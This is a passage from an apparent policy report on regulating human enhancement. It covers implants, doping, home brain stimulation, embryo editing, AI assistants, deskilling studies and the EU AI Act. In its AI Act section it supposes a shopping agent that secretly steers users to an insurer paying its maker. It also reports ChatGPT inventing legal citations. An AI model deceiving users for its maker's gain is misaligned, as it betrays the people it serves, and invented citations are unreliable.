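To protect that worker fully, the law would have to limit what the colleague can gain. It could require the company to ignore the two extra claims, or forbid implants in that line of work. Either rule would take something from the colleague, who accepted the risks of surgery and did more work. As with a general ban, the case for such limits is weaker where other people benefit from the extra work.

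### What a right to refuse would need

A right to refuse could still protect people from orders to accept a device, conditions that require one, and rewards for accepting one. It would have to cover not only implants but also the headsets and stimulators that people are likely to encounter first. It would also need a ban like Indiana's on offering extra pay for accepting a device, or employers could replace a requirement with a bonus that few workers could afford to turn down.

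Proof is a bigger obstacle, because a manager who resents a refusal will rarely say so in writing. Legislators could make the employer show that it would have decided the same way if the worker had accepted the device. The insurance company could do that with its records of claims settled, but a company that relied on vague remarks about "commitment" would find it harder. Workers should also be able to sue without waiting for an official. Washington allows this, but California's law mostly does not after this year's amendments.

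The Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2303* (2026) aims to prevent pressure on employees by forbidding employers even to "request" that they have a chip implanted. Representative Joel McEntire objected to restricting what managers may discuss when no employer had caused any harm. Brianna Thomas, who wrote the bill, replied that a conversation started by the boss leaves room for coercion. Her argument is strong for surgery that mainly benefits the employer, but a ban on mentioning a fatigue monitor that could save a driver's life would go too far. A better rule for such monitors would let the driver choose an equally effective method, such as a camera that detects drooping eyelids, or move to different work without losing pay.

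People also need to be able to change their minds. A worker who regrets an implant may have to pay for its removal after leaving the company. A 2024 Mississippi bill on microchips would have made employers pay for removal. For a brain implant, that duty would have to cover the operation, time off work and care for any lasting injury. It would also have to continue if the employer went bankrupt, perhaps through compulsory insurance.

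## How well have earlier restrictions on enhancement worked?

People who refuse enhancement lose less if few others have it, so it matters whether a general restriction can keep enhancement rare. No government has yet had to enforce a ban on brain implants for healthy people. But governments, universities and sports bodies have restricted other enhancements for years, and the results have varied widely.

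### Prescription stimulants: little enforcement and modest use

Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and amphetamines (such as Adderall) mainly for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil for sleep disorders. Some healthy students and workers take these drugs to concentrate for longer. In the United States, possessing any of them without a prescription is a federal crime, punishable by up to a year in prison for a first offence. Britain also controls methylphenidate and amphetamines, but people there may possess modafinil without a prescription.

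Enforcement mostly ends at the pharmacy, and nobody checks who takes the pills after a patient collects them. In the 2017 Global Drug Survey, an online questionnaire, nearly half of the people who used drugs to improve their mental performance said they got them from friends, and only 4% had their own prescription. Duke University has treated unauthorised use of prescription drugs for academic work as cheating since 2011, but universities generally don't test students before an exam.

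Estimates of how many people take stimulants for enhancement vary widely. *Neuroenhancement as Instrumental Drug Use* describes a review of 28 articles on American students, with rates ranging from 1.7% to 55%. The highest figure came from fraternity members at a single location. Some studies also counted people who took the drugs to get high.

*Pharmacological neuroenhancement and the ability to recover from stress* reports that in a representative survey of 1,128 people in Germany, 4.3% had ever used prescription stimulants without a medical need to improve their thinking or mood, and 2.2% had done so in the past year. Use may be higher in demanding professions. *Prevalence Estimates for Pharmacological Neuroenhancement in Austrian University Students* cites surveys in which about 20% of scientists, surgeons and economists had used some drug for enhancement. A 2008 poll of 1,400 readers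 of *Nature* also found that one in five had done so, but *Pharmacological Neuroenhancement in the Field of Economics* notes that critics suspected people who used the drugs were more likely to respond.

The Global Drug Survey suggests that use is growing. Across 15 countries, the share of respondents who had used stimulants or modafinil for mental performance in the past year rose from 4.9% in 2015 to 13.7% in 2017, and it reached nearly 30% among Americans. But the survey attracts people interested in drugs, and far fewer people answered in 2017, so some of the increase may come from a change in who responded.

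Low use doesn't prove that the law works. Singh, Bard and Jackson (2014) surveyed 877 students in the UK and Ireland for *Robust Resilience and Substantial Interest*. Fewer than 10% had ever tried these drugs for enhancement, but about a third were interested in them. The law may have stopped some of the interested students, but so may side effects, disapproval or not knowing where to buy the pills. In the German survey, 10.2% had used illegal stimulants such as cocaine to improve their thinking or mood, more than twice the share who had used prescription ones. Prohibition alone therefore seems unlikely to explain why so few people take Ritalin to help them work.

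A simpler explanation is that the drugs don't help much. In a 2020 meta-analysis of trials in healthy adults, Roberts and colleagues found that methylphenidate improved test performance by about 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Modafinil's effect was about half as large, and amphetamine had no clear overall effect.

The drugs may also make people work harder without working better. In a 2023 experiment, Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people a placebo and each of three stimulants on separate days, and each time asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that fit within a weight limit. On the drugs, participants spent more time and effort but chose less efficiently. Those who had done better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs. A student who feels more productive after taking a pill could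 therefore be mistaken.

### Doping: why drug tests and surveys disagree

Sports authorities enforce their rules much more actively. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, athletes are responsible for any banned substance in their bodies, however it got there, and intentional doping typically brings a four-year ban. Many top athletes must tell testers where they can be found for an hour each day, and missing three tests in a year is itself an offence.

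Even so, testing appears to catch only a small share of users. Ulrich and colleagues surveyed 2,167 athletes at the World Athletics Championships and the Pan-Arab Games in 2011 and published the results in 2018. According to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, they estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the championships had doped in the past year, but only 0.5% of tests there were positive. At the Pan-Arab Games, the figures were 57.1% and 3.6%.

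The survey used randomised response, which lets people admit to doping without revealing it to the researchers. In one version, each athlete thinks of someone's birthday and keeps it secret. If it falls in the first ten days of a month, the athlete answers a harmless question, such as whether the birthday is between January and June. Otherwise the athlete answers the question about doping. The researchers don't know which question each athlete answered, so a "yes" doesn't show that the athlete doped.

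The researchers can still estimate the total. About a third of the athletes get the harmless question, and about half of those answer "yes". If p is the share who doped and everyone answers honestly, then:

share answering "yes" = (1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × p)

If 46% answer "yes", p is 44%. But careless answers distort the result. If every athlete ticked a box at random, half would answer "yes" and the formula would give a doping rate of 50%. If only 10% had really doped and a fifth of the athletes answered at random, the estimate would be 18%. The estimate could also be too low, if athletes who had doped answered "no" because they didn't trust the method.

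Later research has cast doubt on the highest figures. In *Hidden figures*, Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) used a second anonymous method for the same two events and estimated doping rates of about 21% at the championships and 11% at the Pan-Arab Games. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, but the true rate remains uncertain.

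Direct questions have produced even lower estimates. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* found that 6.5–9.2% of its sample reported using a banned substance or method in the past year without medical permission. Only 2.9% reported the most serious kinds of doping. Athletes may have lied, since admitting to doping could end their careers. American athletes may also dope less than those at the 2011 events.

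These surveys cover a whole year, while a drug test covers only the days or weeks before it, so the two figures should differ even if testing worked perfectly, but the gap is still too large to ignore. Athletes who time their doses well are hard to catch, and if testers catch few users, penalties must be very large to deter doping, as in the earlier bonus-pool example.

Doping persists partly because a tiny improvement can decide a medal and many suppliers sell the drugs. The officials who enforce the rules may also want their own athletes to win, as at the 2014 Winter Olympics, where Russian officials swapped athletes' urine samples to hide doping. Testing still limits doping somewhat, because athletes trying to avoid detection have to take smaller doses or stop before a competition.

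### The Enhanced Games

On 24 May 2026, athletes competed in Las Vegas at the first Enhanced Games, which allow drugs that other competitions ban. The organisers said that 38 of the 42 participants had doped under medical supervision for eight weeks (Muller 2026, *Enhanced Games*). Winners received $250,000, and anyone who beat a world record earned a $1 million bonus.

Aron D'Souza, the founder of the Enhanced Games, promised that the event would "break world records" and change humanity's path. Bangor University's *The Enhanced Games set out to transform sport* (2026) counted one record in 22 events. The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev swam 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the official record. He also wore a type of swimsuit that official competitions ban, so the drugs may not explain his faster time.

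Three athletes who said they were clean won events at the Enhanced Games, although the organisers counted only four participants who had not doped (Irish Examiner, *'Enhanced Games' sees just one world record broken*, 2026). One of these winners, the American sprinter Fred Kerley, ran the 100 metres in 9.97 seconds, well outside his personal best of 9.76.

These results made doping look unimpressive, but they are weak evidence of its effects. Nobody assigned the drugs at random, so the clean athletes may have been better to begin with. Eight weeks is also a short time to build muscle. Comparing the results with official records would further understate the drugs' effects if some record-holders had secretly doped.

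The Games tested the authority of sports bodies more directly. World Aquatics, which governs swimming, called the event a "circus, built on short-cuts". In 2025 it had adopted a rule that lets it exclude people who take part in such events. The threat of exclusion may not be enough to deter swimmers. In *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*, Stewart (2026) reports that Armstrong, an American swimmer who competed without drugs, said eight members of the US national team had asked him how to enter next time. They may be more interested in the prize money than in using drugs.

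The parent company of the Enhanced Games also profits if anti-doping rules lose their authority, because it sells the public many of the substances that its athletes take. A sports body can keep those athletes out of its own races, but it can't stop a company from holding races and using them to advertise its products.

### Home brain stimulation: rules for sellers, few for users

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. Hobbyists can build a device from a nine-volt battery and a few cheap parts. Others buy one ready-made, such as the Foc.us headset, which went on sale to video gamers in 2013.

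Nobody knows how many people use tDCS on themselves. The best description of them comes from Anna Wexler's 2018 survey of 339 people who had bought a device. The typical respondent was a wealthy, highly educated American in their mid-forties. Most wanted to improve their thinking, though some were treating themselves for depression. The survey left out people who built their own devices, and buyers who had lost interest may have been less likely to reply.

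Users' impressions are weak evidence that tDCS works, because people who buy a device expecting a benefit often notice one. When Steenbergen and colleagues tested the Foc.us headset on 24 healthy people, it made their working memory worse. In 2016 a group of researchers warned home users in an open letter that stimulation can affect more of the brain than they intend, and that a gain in one ability may come with a loss in another.

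Regulators have mostly dealt with sellers. In 2013 California's health department announced the recall of a home tDCS kit whose maker had no permission to sell it as a medical device. The EU's strict rules on stimulators also apply to manufacturers. But these rules do little about people who build devices for personal use, and a ban on parts as common as batteries and wire would be impractical to enforce.

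Medical approval could make better devices easier to get. In December 2025 the FDA approved a tDCS headset that patients with depression can use at home with a prescription. A healthy relative could borrow it, as students borrow pills. Authorities have had little reason to worry so far, because home use has caused few known serious injuries and given users no obvious advantage.

### Heritable genome editing: a ban that has mostly held

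Scientists can change the DNA of an embryo with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. A child born from that embryo can pass the change on to later generations. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* found in 2020 that 75 of 96 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions. None of the 96 explicitly allowed it.

The US restriction works through the FDA's budget. For about ten years, Congress has used a clause in its annual spending bills to stop the agency from considering any trial with embryos that carry a heritable modification. The law treats such an application as if the FDA had never received it, so the usual 30-day wait before a trial may begin never starts. *The Regulation of Human Germline Genome Modification in the United States* calls this a de facto moratorium. It is fragile because Congress has to renew it every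 year. Wagner reported in *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA* that a draft spending bill in 2019 left the clause out until a House committee restored it.

Patents provide another barrier. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts licenses two newer editing methods that cause fewer accidental changes. It told the magazine Undark that its written licences prohibit using either method to modify the human germline (*Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, 2026).

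The best-known violation took place in China, where the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A court later found that a third edited baby had been born. It convicted him of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. None of the three had a doctor's qualification, which was part of the case against them, according to BioSpace's *Chinese CRISPR Researcher Receives 3-Year Prison Sentence and $430,000 Fine*. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a crime in itself.

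Chinese scientists expected the prison sentences to deter others, according to Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research*. Nobody has publicly confirmed the birth of another gene-edited child since. But an edited child looks like any other, and the world learned of the twins largely because He Jiankui wanted recognition, so another birth could have been kept secret.

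### The companies that want to edit embryos

Several US companies began pursuing embryo editing in 2025. Two of them, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, have since closed because of money problems and internal conflict, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable editing. Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, then started Origin Genomics. Stein (2026) reported in September that Origin Genomics was trying to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes outweigh the risks.

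Another company, Preventive, has support from Sam Altman and Coinbase's Brian Armstrong, according to Sharma's *This startup wants to edit embryos*. Altman therefore has interests in both embryo editing and brain-computer interfaces. Preventive's co-founder Lucas Harrington said embryo editing could become one of the century's most important technologies "if proven to be safe", according to Piquard's *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (2026).

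These companies might try to avoid the US restriction. Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Undark. Origin Genomics says it will operate only in the United States and obey its laws. But Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which help patients get unapproved treatments, as a legal route, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. It is far from clear that a state law could get around a federal restriction.

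Few couples need embryo editing for medical reasons. Most people who carry a genetic disease can create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and choose a healthy one. A 2019 analysis of 19 genetic disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen US births a year are to couples whose embryos would all carry the disease. Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, concluded from this that the technology is "only for enhancement", and mentioned taller and smarter babies. He thought a well-funded team could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months.

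The present bans on editing embryos have never had to stop something that works well and that many parents want. Nobody yet knows how to produce a smarter baby by editing, because intelligence depends on very many genes as well as on upbringing. CRISPR may also change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, and a clinic can't test every cell without destroying the embryo. In 2025, three organisations for cell and gene therapy estimated that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade and called for a ten-year global ban, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*.

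A related treatment shows what might happen if they did. In "three-person IVF", doctors combine the parents' DNA with a donor's egg, usually to avoid diseases of the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. The United States prohibits it, but clinics in countries without regulation now routinely sell it to foreign patients, according to a STAT investigation summarised by the Center for Genetics and Society in November 2026.

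### What makes a restriction enforceable?

The table compares the four cases on features that seem likely to affect compliance.

| | Stimulants | Doping | Home stimulation | Heritable editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can others detect use?** | Rarely; few people test for it | Sometimes, with frequent tests | Rarely, at home | Difficult after birth, but many staff know |
| **Suppliers** | Many, including friends | Many | Several companies, or the user | Very few |
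| **Need for specialists** | None after the prescription | Helpful | None | Essential |
| **Demand** | Moderate | Very strong among some athletes | Apparently small | Small so far |
| **Agreement that it is wrong** | Mixed | Strong within official sport | Weak | Strong among scientific bodies |
| **Result** | Widespread access, limited use | Persistent evasion | Little control over users | Three known births |

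The ban on heritable editing has held best of the four restrictions. Heritable editing has the fewest suppliers and depends most on specialists. A fertility clinic that broke the ban could lose its licence, and an embryologist who objected could report the plan. But four cases are too few to show which feature matters most, especially since several of the features occur together.

Swimmers set 43 world records at the 2009 world championships, many in polyurethane suits that helped them float. Swimming's governing body banned the suits from 2010, and they disappeared from its races. The athletes and prizes hadn't changed, and swimmers wanted to win as much as those who dope do. The suit ban worked better than doping bans because officials can see a suit before the race starts.

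Three-person IVF and embryo editing both require an IVF clinic and skilled staff, and the same US spending clause blocks both. Patients already travel to clinics abroad for three-person IVF. But no company can yet offer reliable embryo editing, and as far as anyone knows, no patients travel for it. This suggests that a ban on a technology that requires specialists is most effective before the technology works.

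### Would the same be true of implants, headsets and AI assistants?

A brain implant most resembles heritable editing, because few companies can make one and fitting it takes a surgeon and a hospital. It is also easier to detect than a drug, because it shows up on a scan years later, whereas an athlete can stop taking a drug before a test. A country that banned implants for healthy people could therefore expect good compliance at home, at least at first.

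But an implant for enhancement would use the same hardware and surgeons as a medical treatment. A hospital that treats paralysis with implants could have everything it needs to put one in a healthy client, whereas hospitals don't offer embryo editing to any patients. The surgeon would also be a qualified doctor, so a charge like the one against He would be harder to prove. And the client would be an adult taking a personal risk, which fewer people would condemn than an experiment on a future child and its descendants. If implants begin to let patients do things that healthy people can't, a ban on enhancement will face more demand than bans on embryo editing have so far.

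An exam supervisor can spot a headset as easily as a swimming official can spot a banned suit, but using one at home is as private as using a tDCS kit. A ban in the exam hall would work well against a headset that helps only while the student is wearing it, but not against one that helped the student learn the material the month before. Sport has the same problem with steroids, so testers visit athletes during training as well as at competitions, but few people would accept such visits to students' homes.

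Home tDCS is an imperfect guide to regulating AI headsets, because a hobbyist can copy a simple stimulator more easily than a headset whose AI was trained on data from thousands of users. If the headset depends on the company's software, a regulator could order the company to disable a function on every headset. That would give regulators more control than they have over home tDCS, though users might switch to open-source software.

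An AI assistant with no sensor is more like a stimulant pill. People can use it in private without a specialist, and others see only the finished work. It would probably be harder to restrict than stimulants, because some employers now punish staff who avoid AI, whereas employers punish staff who take illegal drugs. Stimulant use may also be modest because the benefits are modest. If an AI assistant can do a day of its user's work in ten minutes, far more people will want it than wanted Ritalin.

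The comparison with pills is weaker for rules that stop short of a ban. A pharmacist cannot control a pill after selling it, but a company that runs an AI assistant on its own servers handles every request. It could apply an age limit or turn off certain functions during an exam, though this would work only if students could not switch to a model running on their own computers.

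## Can rules reach AI enhancement that needs no implant?

Governments can still set rules for brain implants before healthy people have them, but they have missed that chance with AI assistants. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) reports that the share of secondary pupils using generative AI in one Chinese county rose from almost none in 2022 to about 80% by June 2025.

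Some newer products act for their users as well as advising them. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Fortune reported that on 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Meta has a rival agent, Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to the broadcaster CNA, though the number of regular users may be much smaller. AI has also moved into wearables. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Meta's smart glasses, said it sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025.

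AI products that need no implant extend memory, writing and judgement without touching the nervous system, so medical device law mostly does not apply to them. For example, glasses can remind a salesperson of a client's name without changing the salesperson's own memory. If a company sold the same glasses to treat memory loss, it would be claiming a medical purpose, and regulators could demand evidence.

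### Could an assistant count as part of its user?

Erler and Müller distinguish an enhancement, which changes how a person functions, from a tool such as a calculator, which does the work for them. On that view, AI glasses are a tool. But some philosophers think a tool can become part of its user's mind.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it should also count outside. They imagined two people going to a museum in New York. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers held that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he already believed the museum was at that address before he looked.

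A tool counts as part of a person's mind under Clark's later conditions, as Erler and Müller summarise them, only if the person can rely on it being there, uses it regularly, gets information from it easily, and accepts that information more or less automatically. An assistant on a phone is always there and easy to consult, but it can be wrong, and its maker may profit from its advice. The less its user checks its answers, the stronger the case for calling it part of their mind, and the riskier it is to rely on. It also produces claims that its user has never considered, whereas Otto wrote his notebook himself.

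In the position paper *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that AI increasingly affects what people notice and which options they consider before they start to deliberate. They conclude that designers should treat the person and the AI as one system whose parts keep each other in check. They answer the objection that AI has no intentions of its own by saying that their argument depends only on how the interaction changes people's thinking. They accept that nobody has directly validated the framework.

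If courts adopted this view, police who searched an assistant's memory might be searching a mind, and the protection against self-incrimination could apply. Carter and Palermos raised the possibility in 2016 that deleting that memory might be an assault as well as damage to property. A company that withdrew a model might have to justify interfering with its users' mental integrity. A ban on assistants would restrict thought, so a government would need much stronger reasons to impose one.

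Users would lose some protection too. If an assistant's bad advice counted as the user's own thought, it would be harder to hold the company responsible.

Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that depending on something does not make it part of the mind, just as a diver's dependence on an air tank does not make the tank a lung. An AI assistant also differs from a notebook in practice, because a company can change the assistant overnight and millions of other people use the same model.

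Courts can protect what people keep on their devices without settling this dispute. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. It joked that a visitor from Mars might think phones were "an important feature of human anatomy", but it decided the case on privacy grounds.

### How people perform with AI, and after losing it

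People usually do better work while AI is helping them. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and write to their boss about it. They gave a randomly chosen group an assistant built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated people and 0.83 among more educated people. The larger gain would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 89th, and is roughly six times the effect of methylphenidate on healthy adults' test performance, though the tasks were very different.

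The assistant also narrowed the gap between the two groups by three-quarters, which gives some reason to think that enhancement may not widen inequality if everyone has access to it.

However, the person may contribute little to the result. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that covered 106 experiments. It found that people working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI.

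Studies disagree about what happens when people lose access to the AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. Participants had an assistant for about ten minutes and then had to continue alone.

| Task | Correct without AI, after using it | Correct in the group that never had it | Difference in standard deviations |
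|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | −0.42 |

In the first experiment, the researchers excluded people who solved too few practice problems, but weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by asking it for the answers. The effect was less than half as large once the researchers tested everyone beforehand. They also paid participants the same whether or not their answers were right, and removed the AI without warning, so some people may have stopped trying rather than lost a skill. *Does Using AI For 10 Minutes Make You "Lazy And Dumb"?* (2026), by the blogger Health Nerd, argues that the data give little reason to worry about occasional use.

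Cruces and colleagues did pay for good performance, and people who had used the assistant did no worse without it. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates the same time to study an unfamiliar subject and write an essay, with or without AI. Those allowed AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, although the later difference could be due to chance.

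AI's effect on people's skills seems to depend largely on whether they ask it to explain or to do the work. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in maths practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam. Pupils with a tutor designed to make them work through the problems did 127% better in practice and no worse in the exam. Since the researchers decided who got which tool, differences in motivation do not explain the result.

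Adults learning a new skill face a similar risk. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming tool. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those with AI scored 17% lower on an unaided test and were not significantly faster.

### Longer use, at school and in hospital

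*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that short experiments alone do not establish a lasting loss of skill. Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese pupils for up to 30 months. After pupils began using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished assignments 30% faster, but their monthly exam scores fell by 20% within six months. Scores fell by 24% in the high school entrance exam and by 18% in the university entrance exam, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

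These pupils chose when to start using AI, and some may have started because they were already losing interest in school. The pattern still fits the experiments. The losses were concentrated among the 81% of AI users who finished homework so quickly that AI had probably done it for them. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little.

Experienced professionals may lose skills too, but the evidence is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 doctors in Poland who looked for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, they found growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Differences in the patients or the season might explain the fall.

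*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after using AI, across 5,013 colonoscopies. Inexperienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before using AI, 39.5% with it, and 36.3% after it was removed. After adjustment for differences between patients, the final rate was no different from the first. Experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage.

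### Enhancement, dependence or both?

A person is dependent on an assistant, in the sense used here, if they do worse without it than they would have done had they never used it. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors were enhanced while the AI was on and showed no dependence afterwards. The pupils who used an ordinary chatbot showed both enhancement and dependence.

If those pupils' results carried over to a job in which an unaided worker produces 100 units, the worker would produce 148 with AI but, after relying on it, only 83 without it. They would still produce more overall unless they had to work unaided more than about three-quarters of the time. That would be worthwhile in many office jobs, but less so for a doctor who must cope when the system fails or a child who needs today's skills to learn next year's.

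Dependence would also let the company charge more for a product that had not improved. At first, the assistant is worth 48 units to the worker. Once the worker has lost skill, giving it up would leave the worker 65 units worse off.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to how they are used, so its rules can apply whether or not a product reads the brain. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that distorts people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. According to its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, "machine-brain interfaces" could make such manipulation easier by giving more control over the stimuli a person receives.

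The threshold is high. The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. Nobody has to prove that the company intended the harm.

Suppose a shopping agent secretly favours an insurer that pays its maker, and each user spends €200 more than necessary. An authority might prove deception, but €200 may not count as significant harm to one person. The authority would have a better case if it could add up the losses of a million users, since the Act also mentions harm to groups.

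Dependence on an AI assistant will rarely meet this test. A pupil who lets an assistant write an essay usually knows they are doing so, and nobody has deceived them. A related ban on exploiting vulnerabilities such as age comes closer to covering dependence, because the recitals mention harm that accumulates over time. But an authority would have to show that the assistant exploited the pupil's age, and the company could cite the studies that found no loss of skill.

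The Act also bans AI that infers emotions at work or in education, even with consent, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data. The ban therefore covers an employer using AI to infer anger from the way someone types, but not from the words they write. The guidelines also list inferring pupils' attention as an example of a prohibited use, which would probably rule out attention headbands in class. Fatigue does not count as an emotion, so a European mine could use a fatigue headset that California's new law might forbid.

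Stricter duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as AI that marks exams, chooses whom to promote or monitors workers' performance. Makers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. An assistant that helps an employee write a report is not high-risk merely because it makes the employee more capable. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

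| Rule | Harm required | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulation | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | The authority must show the technique, its effect and the harm |
| Ban on inferring emotions at work or school | None | The authority must show the prohibited use |
| High-risk duties | None in the individual case | The maker must show compliance before sale |

Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. People can complain to an authority, but the Act gives them no right to compensation. New EU product liability rules for products sold from 9 December 2026 cover software and make defects easier to prove in technically complex cases. They compensate for medically recognised psychological harm, but probably not for a decline in someone's writing ability.

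### What would it take to prevent people from using assistants?

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority came close to banning ChatGPT nationally when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to bypass internet blocks. The order was more successful at shaping the product, which returned with an age check and a way for users to object to training on their data.

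China has kept ChatGPT out for longer. Strömberg and colleagues note that some pupils used it through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Most pupils didn't need to, because Chinese companies offered their own AI assistants.

To prevent all such use, a government would have to block domestic and foreign services and find the models people had downloaded. Downloaded models run on a home computer without contacting their maker, so officials would have to inspect private machines. They would probably catch few users, so only very large fines would deter people, as in the earlier bonus-pool example. A ban would also conflict with some employers' current requirement that staff use AI.

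### Limits in exams, courts and childhood

Supervision works well in exam rooms. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, about 70% of students used AI when they were allowed to, and almost none did when proctors enforced a ban. Companies can help too. Bloomberg reported that during China's university entrance exam in June 2025, several AI companies switched off the functions that answer questions from photographs.

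Banning AI in exams protects the exam but does not stop pupils from becoming dependent on AI beforehand. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes research on maths placement tests in which the share of word problems answered correctly fell on supervised tests, from about 80% before ChatGPT to about 60% after it, but rose on unsupervised ones. Scores on graphing problems, which were harder to give to a chatbot, did not fall. The Chinese pupils knew that supervised exams would decide their future, yet most of those who used AI still appear to have let it do their homework.

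Courts have mostly allowed lawyers to use AI and punished them for submitting its mistakes. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded hundreds of similar incidents worldwide by the end of 2025. Penalties have not stopped the practice, though it might be more common without them. Judges can spot an invented case by looking it up, but they have no reliable way to tell whether a sound argument came from AI.

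Age limits are harder to enforce because children use AI at home. Italy passed a law in 2025 that requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI, but it is too early to know its effect. Experience with video games is discouraging. In 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 7 billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had become less common. Their data did not separate children from adults, so the study might have missed a decline among children.

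Schools have more control over the tools they provide, and could choose a tutor like the one in Bastani's experiment, which makes pupils do the work. But a pupil who only wants the answer can still open an ordinary chatbot at home.

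## Can national rules hold against military and international competition?

A government that restricts enhancement can't control what other governments allow. It may relax its rules for fear that a rival's workers or soldiers will outperform its own, and its citizens may travel to places where enhancement is legal.

### The US-China rivalry: approvals, plans and accusations

Staff at the US congressional commission on biotechnology (NSCEB) warned in *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) that China was becoming the world leader in BCIs. Their strongest evidence was that China had approved an implant for patients, while the United States had none on the market. They added that at least six federal bodies fund or regulate BCIs without shared milestones. Funding for the BRAIN Initiative, the main source of US government money for brain research, had fallen by about half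 in three years.

Other parts of their case are weaker. The staff wrote that new treatments for neurological conditions have a 5.9% chance of getting from a first trial to FDA approval and take 11.1 years on average, but the study they cited covers drugs. They also wrote that China has no privacy or security rules specific to neural data to slow it down, but the United States has no such federal law either, and China's general privacy law requires separate consent for sensitive personal information. The gap in approvals may also close, since the FDA let Neuralink start its pivotal trial less than three months after the paper appeared.

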